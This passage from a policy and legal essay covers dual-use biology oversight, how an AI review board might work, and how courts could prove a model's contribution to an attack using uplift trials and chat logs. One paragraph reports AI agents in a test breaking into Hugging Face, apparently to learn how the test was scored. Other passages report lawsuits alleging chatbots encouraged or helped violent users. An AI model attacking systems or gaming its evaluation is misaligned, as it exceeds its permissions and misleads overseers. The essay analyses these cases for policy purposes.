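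In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 people in Geneva, many of them flu specialists, and most supported publishing both papers in full. Two expert groups had reached opposite conclusions about the same experiments within two months.

The advisory board met again at the end of March. By then the researchers had revised their papers, and Fouchier had explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, although many people thought they had. Members also heard that health officials could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that the government had found no workable way to share the details with selected scientists only. The board now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by June, Fouchier's after the Dutch government had granted an export license.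 Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against, complained that the organizers had designed the meeting to produce that outcome.

The reversal is defensible. The board took account of new facts within four months, and it could consider factors that a risk ratio omits, such as the value of the findings to public health and whether its first recommendation was practical. The new information about the ferrets made the virus seem less dangerous, but the difficulty of sharing the details had no bearing on the danger. Without a stated threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the papers had become safe enough or the members had decided to tolerate more risk. The result on Fouchier's paper also depended on who was voting, since three switched votes would have produced a tie.

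The board had also started too late. The experiments were finished and Fouchier had already described his at a conference, so the only remaining question was who could read about them.

### From advice to a condition of funding

In the same week as the board's second vote, the government issued its first DURC policy, which required federal agencies to check the research they funded. A second policy in 2014 gave universities and other institutions most of the work. Together the two policies created this procedure:

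1. The lead scientist checks whether the project uses any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins.
2. A committee at the institution checks whether the project could produce any of seven listed effects, most of which resemble those in the Fink report.
3. If so, the committee decides whether the work "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technology that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat.
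4. If the answer is yes, the institution writes a risk-mitigation plan for the funding agency to approve. The plan may change the experiment, tighten security or limit what the scientists publish.
5. The agency can suspend or end the funding of those who don't comply.

The first two steps are a filter that a scientist can apply in an afternoon. The third leaves the committee to make most of the choices that an uplift figure depends on. It doesn't specify an attacker, and "significant" is no clearer here than in a company's policy. The word "directly" comes closest to a measure. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) refers to results that someone could misapply with "no, or only minor, modification". A reviewer can therefore ask how much work the attacker would still have to do, which is easier to answer than how much the attacker has gained.

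That 2024 policy divided the research into two categories. Category 1 kept the old structure with a longer list of agents. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy* explains that a project fell into this category only if it involved a listed agent and a reasonably anticipated listed outcome, and then the funding agency decided. Category 2 covered enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, whatever pathogen the scientists had started with, and also required review by the federal department. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called the policy a major step forward.

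NIH planned to apply the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025 (NIH, 2025). On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in specified ways. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dates from 20 July 2026. It drops the list of agents and applies to any biological agent. It again lists seven outcomes, and Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* traces most of them to the Fink report. Federal agencies may not fund a project that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, if the project could also have significant negative consequences for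 society. If a project only has the potential to achieve one of them, a single federal review body must first advise whether the ban applies.

A project has the potential to produce an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The 2024 policy had explained "reasonably anticipated" in nearly the same words. Suppose experts put the chance that an experiment makes a virus more transmissible at 3%. That is probably non-trivial, so the review body has to review the project. If the body considers 3% substantial, the agency can't fund the project; otherwise it can. The policy gives no figure for "non-trivial" or "substantial".

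ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the federal office for health emergencies, describes the change as a move from "complex and subjective policies" to "a single, clear standard". The new policy replaces several documents with one, but its standard is no less subjective. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a guide for lawyers, points out that institutions can't tell whether research falls under either term by checking a list of pathogens. The policy's text is also not fully consistent, since it allows potential gain-of-function research after review but defines the risk-mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow" such research.

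As of December 2026, the new system is still incomplete. The review body was due by 18 October. The policy set two different deadlines for agencies to publish guidance, 17 November in one part and 16 January 2027 in another. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance yet.

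### How consistent the reviews have been

Outsiders can hardly check case-by-case reviews. Under guidance from 2017, which preceded the two categories, the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed proposals for work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Its committee considered only about three projects in the first four years. Such research may be rare, or too few proposals may have reached the committee. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department published neither the committee's assessments nor the number of projects that scientists withdrew after referral. Officials argued that confidentiality lets reviewers speak candidly.

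One dispute over what counts as a gain of function resembles an argument over the baseline for uplift. NIH had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which scientists modified a bat coronavirus, and the modified virus could infect human cells. Both sides accepted that result, but critics said a 2014 pause on funding for some gain-of-function research should have covered the work. Defenders answered that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the scientists had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly agreed with the defenders.

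The Congressional Research Service reports that local review programs also differ widely, depending on each institution's expertise, resources and attitude to safety. The same proposal might therefore pass at one university and need a plan at another. Researchers could measure this variation by sending identical proposals to several committees and comparing their decisions.

Reviews are harder to keep consistent when they are done quickly. On 18 June 2025 NIH told the institutions it funds to search their ongoing projects for dangerous gain-of-function research by 30 June, according to the notice reproduced by the University of Maine. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that NIH then paused 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Critics cited in the article object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of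 the paused antibody research did not directly involve a pathogen.

The article reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the new policy could prove both too lax and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Specialists interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry about preparedness for the next outbreak. Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy's open-ended wording because no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment. Lipsitch's complaint is the most serious for anyone who wants to copy the model. Some committees can apply a vague test too strictly while others apply it too laxly, whereas a badly chosen number errs in only one direction and a legislature can correct it.

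### Reviewing a model instead of an experiment

A reviewer of dual-use research of concern knows who will do the experiment, where and why. A board that reviewed an AI model before release would know none of this about the model's users. It would have to forecast millions of conversations, and its approval would cover all of them.

Case-by-case review would also delay the release of AI models. The federal review body has 90 days for an ordinary case and 30 for an urgent one, whereas AI companies usually release a model within weeks of training it. A board could avoid a backlog by reviewing several models at once, but each release would still come about three months later. Companies would resist that delay, though drug approval takes much longer.

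The largest difference is the sanction. Under the July 2026 policy, an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and eligibility for new life-science funds for up to five years. A university that receives $200 million a year could therefore lose $1 billion over that period. New York's frontier law caps the fine for a repeat violation at $3 million, although the companies it covers are far richer. The US government doesn't fund the training of the leading commercial models, so it has no grants to withdraw. It could write similar conditions into its contracts with developers, but a developer could turn down the contract and release the model anyway.

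Biology has the same gap on a smaller scale. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the private sector does a quarter of US research on human pathogens. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reported on 17 November that, according to the July policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation. An AI review board would need a statute with its own penalties from the start.

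An agency can stop an experiment halfway by cutting off its funding, but publishing a model's weights is as irreversible as publishing the bird flu papers. In 2012, the advisory board gave up on partial publication because officials couldn't arrange for only the right people to see the details. Companies that keep their weights private can control who gets access, and Anthropic already does something like this with Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.

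Case-by-case review could apply to users as well as to models. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people may have used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic found it hard to determine anyone's intent from the conversations and concluded that companies need evidence about the account and the institution behind it. A university committee that has reviewed a virologist's project could supply that evidence, and a company could require proof of the review before switching off its biology safeguards for that person. This would not prevent misuse of a model with published weights, and it would depend on committees whose standards vary.

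### What an AI law could borrow

The list of effects is the easiest part to copy. Scientists can use it to see in advance which results will bring scrutiny, and no one has to estimate a success rate. An AI statute could similarly list kinds of help, such as help with making a pathogen more transmissible, and require review of any model that provides them. Reviewers should not base their decision on the list alone, since a model may explain a listed effect only at the level of a textbook.

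A written rationale would matter more for AI than it has for biology, because a court may later have to review the decision. The bird flu board published its reasons, so critics could at least see which facts had changed. An AI board could do the same with the dangerous details removed. It should state which attacker it had in mind, what it assumed that attacker could do without the model, and how much weight it gave each reason. Later boards could then treat like cases alike, and their decisions would slowly build the precedent now missing for words such as "material".

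The 2014 policy also required institutions to let scientists appeal a finding that their work was DURC. A developer should have the same right, preferably before a second panel with different members. But if only developers could appeal, appeals would correct only the decisions that were too strict. The July 2026 policy partly addresses decisions that are too lenient. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals involve such research, and each year the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers, chosen at random. A regulator could likewise audit a random share of companies' findings that a model is below a threshold, because nobody outside the company would otherwise have much reason to examine them.

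US officials have so far not applied this kind of review to AI itself. The 2024 policy offered only voluntary guidance on computational work. The July 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make what the computer has designed. That boundary is convenient for the funding agencies because a laboratory experiment needs money and a place to work, but it does little about an attacker who uses a published design tool and never applies for a grant. For AI more broadly, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

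Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards, in place of the current voluntary consultations. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a possible reviewer. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins center, told Bettelheim and Owens the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for "high-end national security risks". Researchers from six universities have complained that developers often release specialized biological models without basic safety assessments, a practice that other parts of the life sciences would not tolerate.

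The Risky Research Review Act, a bill in Congress, would create an executive branch board that votes on whether an agency may fund a high-risk project. Unlike the bird flu board's decisions, its decisions would be binding, but they would cover only federal funding. To give a board the same power over AI models, Congress would have to let it delay a private company's release, and the company would probably demand to know what standard the board was using.

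## Proving after an attack that a model contributed

After an attack, a court can examine what the attacker did with a model instead of forecasting how people might use it. A victim who sues the developer must show that the attacker used the model and acted on its answers, and that the attack would have failed or done less harm without the model. The victim must also persuade the court to hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime.

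### Finding the conversation

The best evidence is the record of what the attacker asked and how the model answered, if it still exists. Under policies in force in 2025, Anthropic could keep conversations for up to two years if its safety filters had flagged them, and OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it. An attacker who plans for a year and deletes each chat may therefore leave almost nothing with the company. American companies must preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but they rarely have reason to expect one before the attack.

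Some business customers arrange for the provider to store nothing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that disclosed five biology cases, describes a platform that, under such an arrangement, gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. If one of those scientists had later attacked someone, part of the conversation might have been with the competitor's model, and there might have been no record of the rest.

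An account doesn't identify a person either. In another of the five cases, a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In a hacking case, the attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so the account records would have pointed first to the key's owner.

An attacker's chat history may name the wrong model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. If the accusation is correct, a victim could sue the company named in the chat history and later discover that another company's model had written the answers.

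Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no provider log, so investigators need the attacker's computer. Because the weights never change, investigators who recover the attacker's questions and settings can put the same questions to the same model many times and report how often it gives the dangerous answer. That may be impossible with a model that its developer has withdrawn. The researcher in Anthropic's bird flu case had to change models partway through the project because the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.

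Investigators had a much fuller record of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during a test. METR, which investigated independently, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 had joined the attack. It also had enough of the agents' written reasoning to conclude that they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. No human attacker took part, so the logs covered nearly everything that mattered. In a misuse case, the logs don't cover what the person does away from the computer, and investigators must connect a model's answer to something the person later bought, built or did.

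### Evidence from the pathogen

Laboratory analysis of a biological weapon can help identify the attacker, but even that is difficult. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. Scientists working with the FBI found four distinctive genetic variants in the spores and looked for them in more than 1,000 laboratory samples. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced them to a flask in the care of Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and the Justice Department later named him as the sole attacker.

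In 2011 a National Academies committee concluded that the science alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the flask, but the committee thought investigators had not fully ruled out other explanations, such as the same variants arising independently. Even a perfect match would have identified only the flask, which other people could also have used.

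The spores would have looked the same whether Ivins had consulted a chatbot, a colleague or a textbook. Genetic analysis might reveal that someone had used a biological design tool. But Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarizes a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that AI could design agents that escape existing attribution methods. The commission also warned that the country is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next attack.

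*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats attribution as a form of deterrence and covers liability for AI models separately, in an appendix. This makes sense because a government can identify and punish an attacker without knowing whether a model helped. The report also warns that capabilities once limited to state programs are increasingly available to others. That would mean more suspects and make seized computers and chat logs more important as evidence.

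### Whether the attack would have happened anyway

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned Joshua Banka, who died after a drug binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Burrage faced a 20-year minimum sentence if Banka's death "resulted from" the heroin. Banka had several drugs in his body, and medical experts could not say whether he would have lived without the heroin. The trial judge told jurors that the heroin had to be only a contributing cause.

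All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that instruction. The Court pointed out that Congress could have written "substantial" or "contributing" factor but had used language that requires a but-for cause. Justice Scalia also asked whether, under the looser test, a drug would have to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%, and thought criminal law could not tolerate such uncertainty. An uplift threshold defined only as "material" raises the same difficulty.

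A but-for cause need not be the main cause. Scalia gave the example of poison that kills a man weakened by disease who would have lived without the poison. An AI model that supplies the one step an attacker could not work out is a but-for cause, even if the attacker did everything else alone. But a model that wrote half the plan is not a but-for cause if the attacker would have found the same material in an afternoon and done the same harm.

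The but-for test gives a strange result when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause, so courts usually make an exception and hold both fire-setters liable. The Supreme Court left this situation open in *Burrage*, according to SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States*. The exception could apply if an attacker received the same correct instructions from two chatbots and relied on both. It fits poorly if the attacker used only one, because the other contributed nothing to the attack. The developer would still argue that the attacker would have asked the other chatbot. Experts could test that claim by putting the same questions to the version of the rival model available at the time.

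If the attacker used two chatbots and nobody can tell which one supplied the crucial step, the victim could cite *Summers v. Tice* (1948). In that case, two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and one of them hit him in the eye. California's highest court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. A court might place the same burden on the two developers, but the victim would first have to show that both had been negligent.

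Many states ask jurors whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California's standard jury instruction adds that conduct does not qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it, unless several causes were each sufficient to produce it. The phrase "materially contribute" in the state laws on frontier models is closer to the wording that Congress did not choose for the statute interpreted in *Burrage*. An attorney general enforcing those laws may therefore not have to prove but-for causation, while a victim suing for negligence usually will.

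### From a risk ratio to one attacker

Suppose the victim can prove that the attacker used a model, but the conversation is gone. The only evidence about causation may then be a trial. Let N people attempt the task, with a success rate of p₀ without the model and p₁ with it. With the model, N × p₁ people succeed, of whom N × p₀ would have succeeded anyway. The share of successes that the model caused is:

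(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

RR is the risk ratio, and courts and statisticians call the result the probability of causation. The table applies the formula to a doubling of risk and to the ratios and 95% intervals from two biological uplift trials. A ratio below 1 gives a negative number, which the table treats as zero.

| Risk ratio | Where it comes from | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task | 30% (0% to 62%) |
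| 2 | Illustration | 50% |
| 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Zhang and colleagues, problems at a computer | 76% (62% to 85%) |

On these figures alone, the victim would lose with a risk ratio of 1.42 and win with one of 4.16. A ratio of exactly 2 leaves the evidence evenly balanced, so the victim would lose there too. But the 4.16 compares accuracy on biology problems, not completed attacks, so the 76% is closer to the chance that a correct answer was due to the model than to the chance that an attack was due to it. A prosecutor, who must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, would need a much higher ratio. Courts don't put a number on that standard, but a 95% probability of causation would require a risk ratio of 20.

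Several courts have turned this arithmetic into a "doubling of risk" rule. When *Daubert*, the case about a morning sickness drug, returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the judges required statistical evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Because no expert could tell what had caused a particular child's condition, the families lost. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach to the same drug in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997).

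Other courts treat a doubling of risk as one piece of evidence. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), an asbestos worker's widow relied on a study that found such workers had about 1.5 times the usual risk of colon cancer. New Jersey's highest court let her expert try to strengthen the case by ruling out other causes, such as diet and family history. The Ninth Circuit also accepted that a ratio below 2 could be enough when combined with evidence about the individual. This approach is better for misuse uplift because the average from an uplift study can be badly wrong for one attacker.

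The attacker may not resemble the participants. In the earlier five-step example, the same model gave a risk ratio of 3.8 for a novice and 1.5 for a trained person. The probability of causation would be about 74% for the novice and 33% for the trained person, so the victim and the developer would argue about the attacker's skill before arguing about the model.

The formula also works only if the model never makes anyone fail. Suppose 4 of 100 people succeed with the model and 4 of 100 succeed without it. The ratio is 1 and the formula gives zero. But the model's bad advice may have caused two people to fail who would have succeeded alone, while its good advice helped two others succeed who would have failed. The model would then have caused half of the successes in its group. This is realistic, given how much wrong advice Rodriguez and colleagues found in Active Site's transcripts.

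A trial that counts only final successes also doesn't measure whether a model makes an attack happen sooner. Active Site's participants grew cells about six days sooner with models. If an attacker would have succeeded six days later without the model, the ratio for eventual success is 1. But the people in the building on the day of the attack might not have been there six days later, so the model could still be a but-for cause of the harm to them.

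### What a log can prove

A conversation can show how the help affected a particular attacker. Suppose the risk ratio of 1.42 puts the probability of causation at 30%. Investigators then learn that the attacker had failed for two weeks, described the failure to a model, received a correct diagnosis, changed the procedure the next day and succeeded. If that sequence is five times as likely when the model made the difference as when it didn't, the odds rise from about 0.42 to 2.1:

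2.1 ÷ (1 + 2.1) ≈ 68%

The factor of five is invented, and jurors would estimate the real one informally. But the example shows how a victim could win even with a trial result well below a doubling.

Anthropic describes a case in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. If a later rocket had flown correctly after a change that Claude suggested, the conversation would have been strong evidence of causation. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service.

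A log can also help the developer, for instance by showing that the attacker already knew the method or ignored the answer. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical, because its safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models, but a jury might infer a great deal of help from the number of messages. In the case involving relatives of the smallpox virus, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis, in about an hour. The log would show what the model wrote, but not how long the scientist would have taken alone or whether anyone did the experiments.

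Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and many technical details, so outsiders can't check its estimates of uplift. A company also has an interest in finding that its own model helped only a little. In a lawsuit, the victim's experts would need to read the conversations themselves.

### Responsibility for someone else's crime

Proving but-for causation may not be enough, because the attacker chose to commit a crime. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as an intervening act that relieves an earlier, careless person of liability. The usual exception is a crime that the careless person had a duty to guard against. For example, a landlord who leaves a building's front door broken can't easily avoid liability for a burglary, because the duty to repair the door exists partly to keep burglars out.

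A developer that has published a plan for preventing biological attacks would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. It could still argue that it could not have foreseen this attack by this user, and that it owed the victims no duty. The strongest rebuttal would be evidence that the developer promised a specific safeguard, left it out, and thereby allowed the model to give the answer the attacker used.

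Some victims may instead accuse the developer of aiding the attacker. This can make causation easier to prove, since an accomplice may be guilty even if the crime would have succeeded without the help, but the case then depends heavily on what the developer knew. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the Islamic State group use their services, relying on a law against "knowingly providing substantial assistance" to international terrorism.

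The justices unanimously rejected the claim. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, a defendant must have helped with the particular attack, not just with the group's activities in general. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) writes that failing to act is not enough, and that courts must weigh knowledge and substantial assistance together, so weaker proof of one requires stronger proof of the other.

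A chatbot that answers an attacker's technical questions is more closely connected to the attack than a social network that hosts propaganda. But the developer usually knows less about the attacker's plan than the word "knowingly" suggests, so the victim would need strong proof that the help was substantial, which would make uplift relevant again. The Court left room for claims against companies that sell unusually dangerous goods to terrorists, which might include a biology model offered to them without safeguards. That room is narrow. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court unanimously rejected a claim that gun makers had aided traffickers by supplying dealers while knowing that some of them sold guns illegally.

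### The lawsuits over violence

The suits victims have filed so far concern shootings and killings within families, not biological or chemical weapons. No court appears to have ruled on causation in any of the suits described here.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed at Florida State University in April 2025, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused shooter, Phoenix Ikner, with weapons and timing, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*. State authorities had already disclosed that the chatbot gave him information about where and when he would find the most people, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI replies that the information was public. This is an argument about the baseline, meaning what Ikner could have learned without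 ChatGPT, and it is probably a good one on some points, since students can see for themselves when a campus is busy.

Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" Ikner's delusions (Gold, 2026). If she can prove that he would not have attacked otherwise, this may be the stronger causal claim, because it would not matter whether he could have carried out the attack without ChatGPT's help. Uplift trials can't help her prove this, because they measure whether participants can do something they already have a reason to try.

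On foreseeability, Joshi claims that OpenAI "should have realized" that Ikner's messages taken together would lead to mass casualties (LegalReader, *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI argued in response to one of the Florida suits that it could not have known Ikner's plan and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026). Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of the company in April 2026.

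Other plaintiffs have alleged both encouragement and practical help. In a suit over a North Carolina woman's alleged plot to kill her husband, the plaintiff claims that ChatGPT fueled her delusions about him and then wrote a "personalized plan" for the murder, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and himself in Connecticut in 2025, sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The estate relies on encouragement, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced the son's belief that his mother was plotting against him.

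The largest group of cases is about whether OpenAI should have warned the police before a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. The plaintiffs in 41 suits say that two employees had found the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for a report.

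This theory doesn't require uplift, but it has its own long causal chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that police had a 60% chance of acting on a warning and that their action had a 70% chance of preventing the shooting. The combined chance is 42% (0.60 × 0.70), so the plaintiffs would fall short of "more likely than not" even though each step met that standard. The attack came eight months after the account was closed, which makes the second figure especially hard to estimate.

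Each side emphasizes different evidence. OpenAI asked in September to move the cases to Canada because the police officers, mental-health providers and much of the other causation evidence are there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). British Columbia's government, which is also suing, responds that the most important evidence is the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, which are in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). The Canadian witnesses are more relevant to whether a warning would have worked, and the American records to what OpenAI knew.

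On 18 November OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits. It argues that the chats are protected speech and that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to protect people from a dangerous patient, a duty California's highest court created in *Tarasoff* (1976). Infobae reports that OpenAI also cited the logs, in which use of the account dropped from about 30 messages a day to about three after October 2025 and none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These figures weaken any claim that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI should have acted on the earlier messages.

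OpenAI wants the full history to stay sealed, arguing that disclosure could harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district object that this would hide more than 4,000 pages and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing for 17 December on whether to move the cases to Canada and on a request by the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal* to unseal the records.

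## Drafting a threshold and testing it on published results

A drafter could replace "materially contribute" with something measurable, as in the illustrative clause below. Nobody has enacted or proposed this clause.

> (1) A developer must apply the safeguards in section 5 before releasing a model that gives covered uplift.
>
> (2) A model gives covered uplift if, with its safeguards off, it makes novices at least twice as likely to complete a listed task within eight weeks as they would be with the public internet and software of 31 December 2021.
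>
> (3) A novice is a person who has completed at least one college course in biology and has at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience.
>
> (4) A listed task is a harmless laboratory procedure that the State AI Office has chosen to stand in for a step in making a virus.
>
> (5) If no novice completes the task without the model, a success rate of at least 5% with the model counts as a doubling.
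>
> (6) The Office decides whether a model gives covered uplift and publishes its reasons. It has the burden of proof and must find that covered uplift is more likely than not.

Most of these elements come from published work. The two-week limit on experience comes from Active Site, and the minimum of one course follows Gupta and colleagues. Without that minimum, a developer could recruit people so unprepared that almost everyone would fail with or without the model. The 2021 baseline comes from OpenAI. Researchers can't recreate the internet of 2021, so they would have to block AI tools on today's web and accept that some pages are newer.

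Few thresholds limit the attacker's time or money, although either can decide whether someone succeeds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's March 2025 threshold assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. An eight-week limit is easier to test but less realistic. Gupta and colleagues gave the imagined attacker $7,500 in most of their scenarios.

The doubling is an arbitrary choice. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. In Active Site's internet-only arm, 6.6% of participants completed all three core tasks. A 15-point rise would multiply that rate by about 3.3, while a doubling would add only 6.6 points.

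### Three published results

Only Active Site's laboratory trial comes close to meeting the whole clause. The other two results below come from written or computer work, and one of them concerns experts. If a court ignored those differences and applied only the doubling, it would reach these verdicts:

| Result | Ratio | At least 1.5? | At least 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues, typical task) | 1.42 | No | No |
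| Novices at a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 | Yes | Yes |
| Experts writing plans (Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview) | 1.7 (0.64 ÷ 0.37) | Yes | No |

Only the result for novices at a computer passes at a threshold of 2. But its published figure of 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracy rates. Zhang and colleagues label its interval as an odds-ratio interval, and an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy from 5% to about 18%, close to the reported rise from about 5% to just over 17%. The ratio of those reported rates is about 3.4. That still passes easily, but it lowers the probability of causation calculated earlier from 76% to about 71%.

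The result for experts is less certain. Anthropic ran two uplift trials of Mythos Preview, and *Section 2*, an outside summary of its system card, gives different scores for the virology trial, 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for an "agentic" version of the model. Their ratio is 2.5, which would pass. These scores may come from a different trial than the one in the table, or from a model working without a human expert. A statute would therefore have to specify which comparison counts when a developer reports several.

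### The task matters more than the number

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 changes one verdict of the three, that of the experts. Changing the task can reverse the verdict at either number, even within one study. These are average scores from four of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues set:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
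| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| A biological coding problem | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology problems | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Any threshold between 1 and 5 leads to opposite verdicts on the practical virology questions and the long virology problems. For the long problems, the researchers gave everyone the most useful scientific paper, and the comparison group did so well that even a perfect score with the models would have produced a ratio of only 1.7, so no model could have reached a threshold of 2. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how much the models could have helped.

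Individual models show the same pattern. According to the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.5 when people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and 1.82 when the task was to reconstruct a virus, so it would exceed a threshold of 2 only on the first task. Repeating a similar task can also change whether a model exceeds the threshold. The review lists a ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on acquisition plans, taken from the model's system card, but 1.5 in a later trial.

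The choice of actor can matter almost as much. Experts without AI averaged 22.2% on the practical virology questions. If access to the models had raised their average to 27.7%, the novices' average with AI, their score would have risen by a factor of 1.25. The experts might well have scored higher, but they would have needed about 44% to show a doubling, while the novices needed just over 10%.

Small differences among novices may matter less. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that prior biology experience changed how much the models helped people grow cells (P = 0.27), although their trial was too small to rule out a difference. A drafter should therefore spend more effort on choosing the tasks and separating novices from experts than on deciding whether a novice may have taken one biology course or two.

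### When the whole interval must exceed the threshold

Comparing the estimate with the threshold roughly matches the civil standard of proof, because the true ratio is about as likely to be above the estimate as below it. A stricter clause could require the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 2, so the state would have to be about 97.5% sure that the true ratio is above 2.

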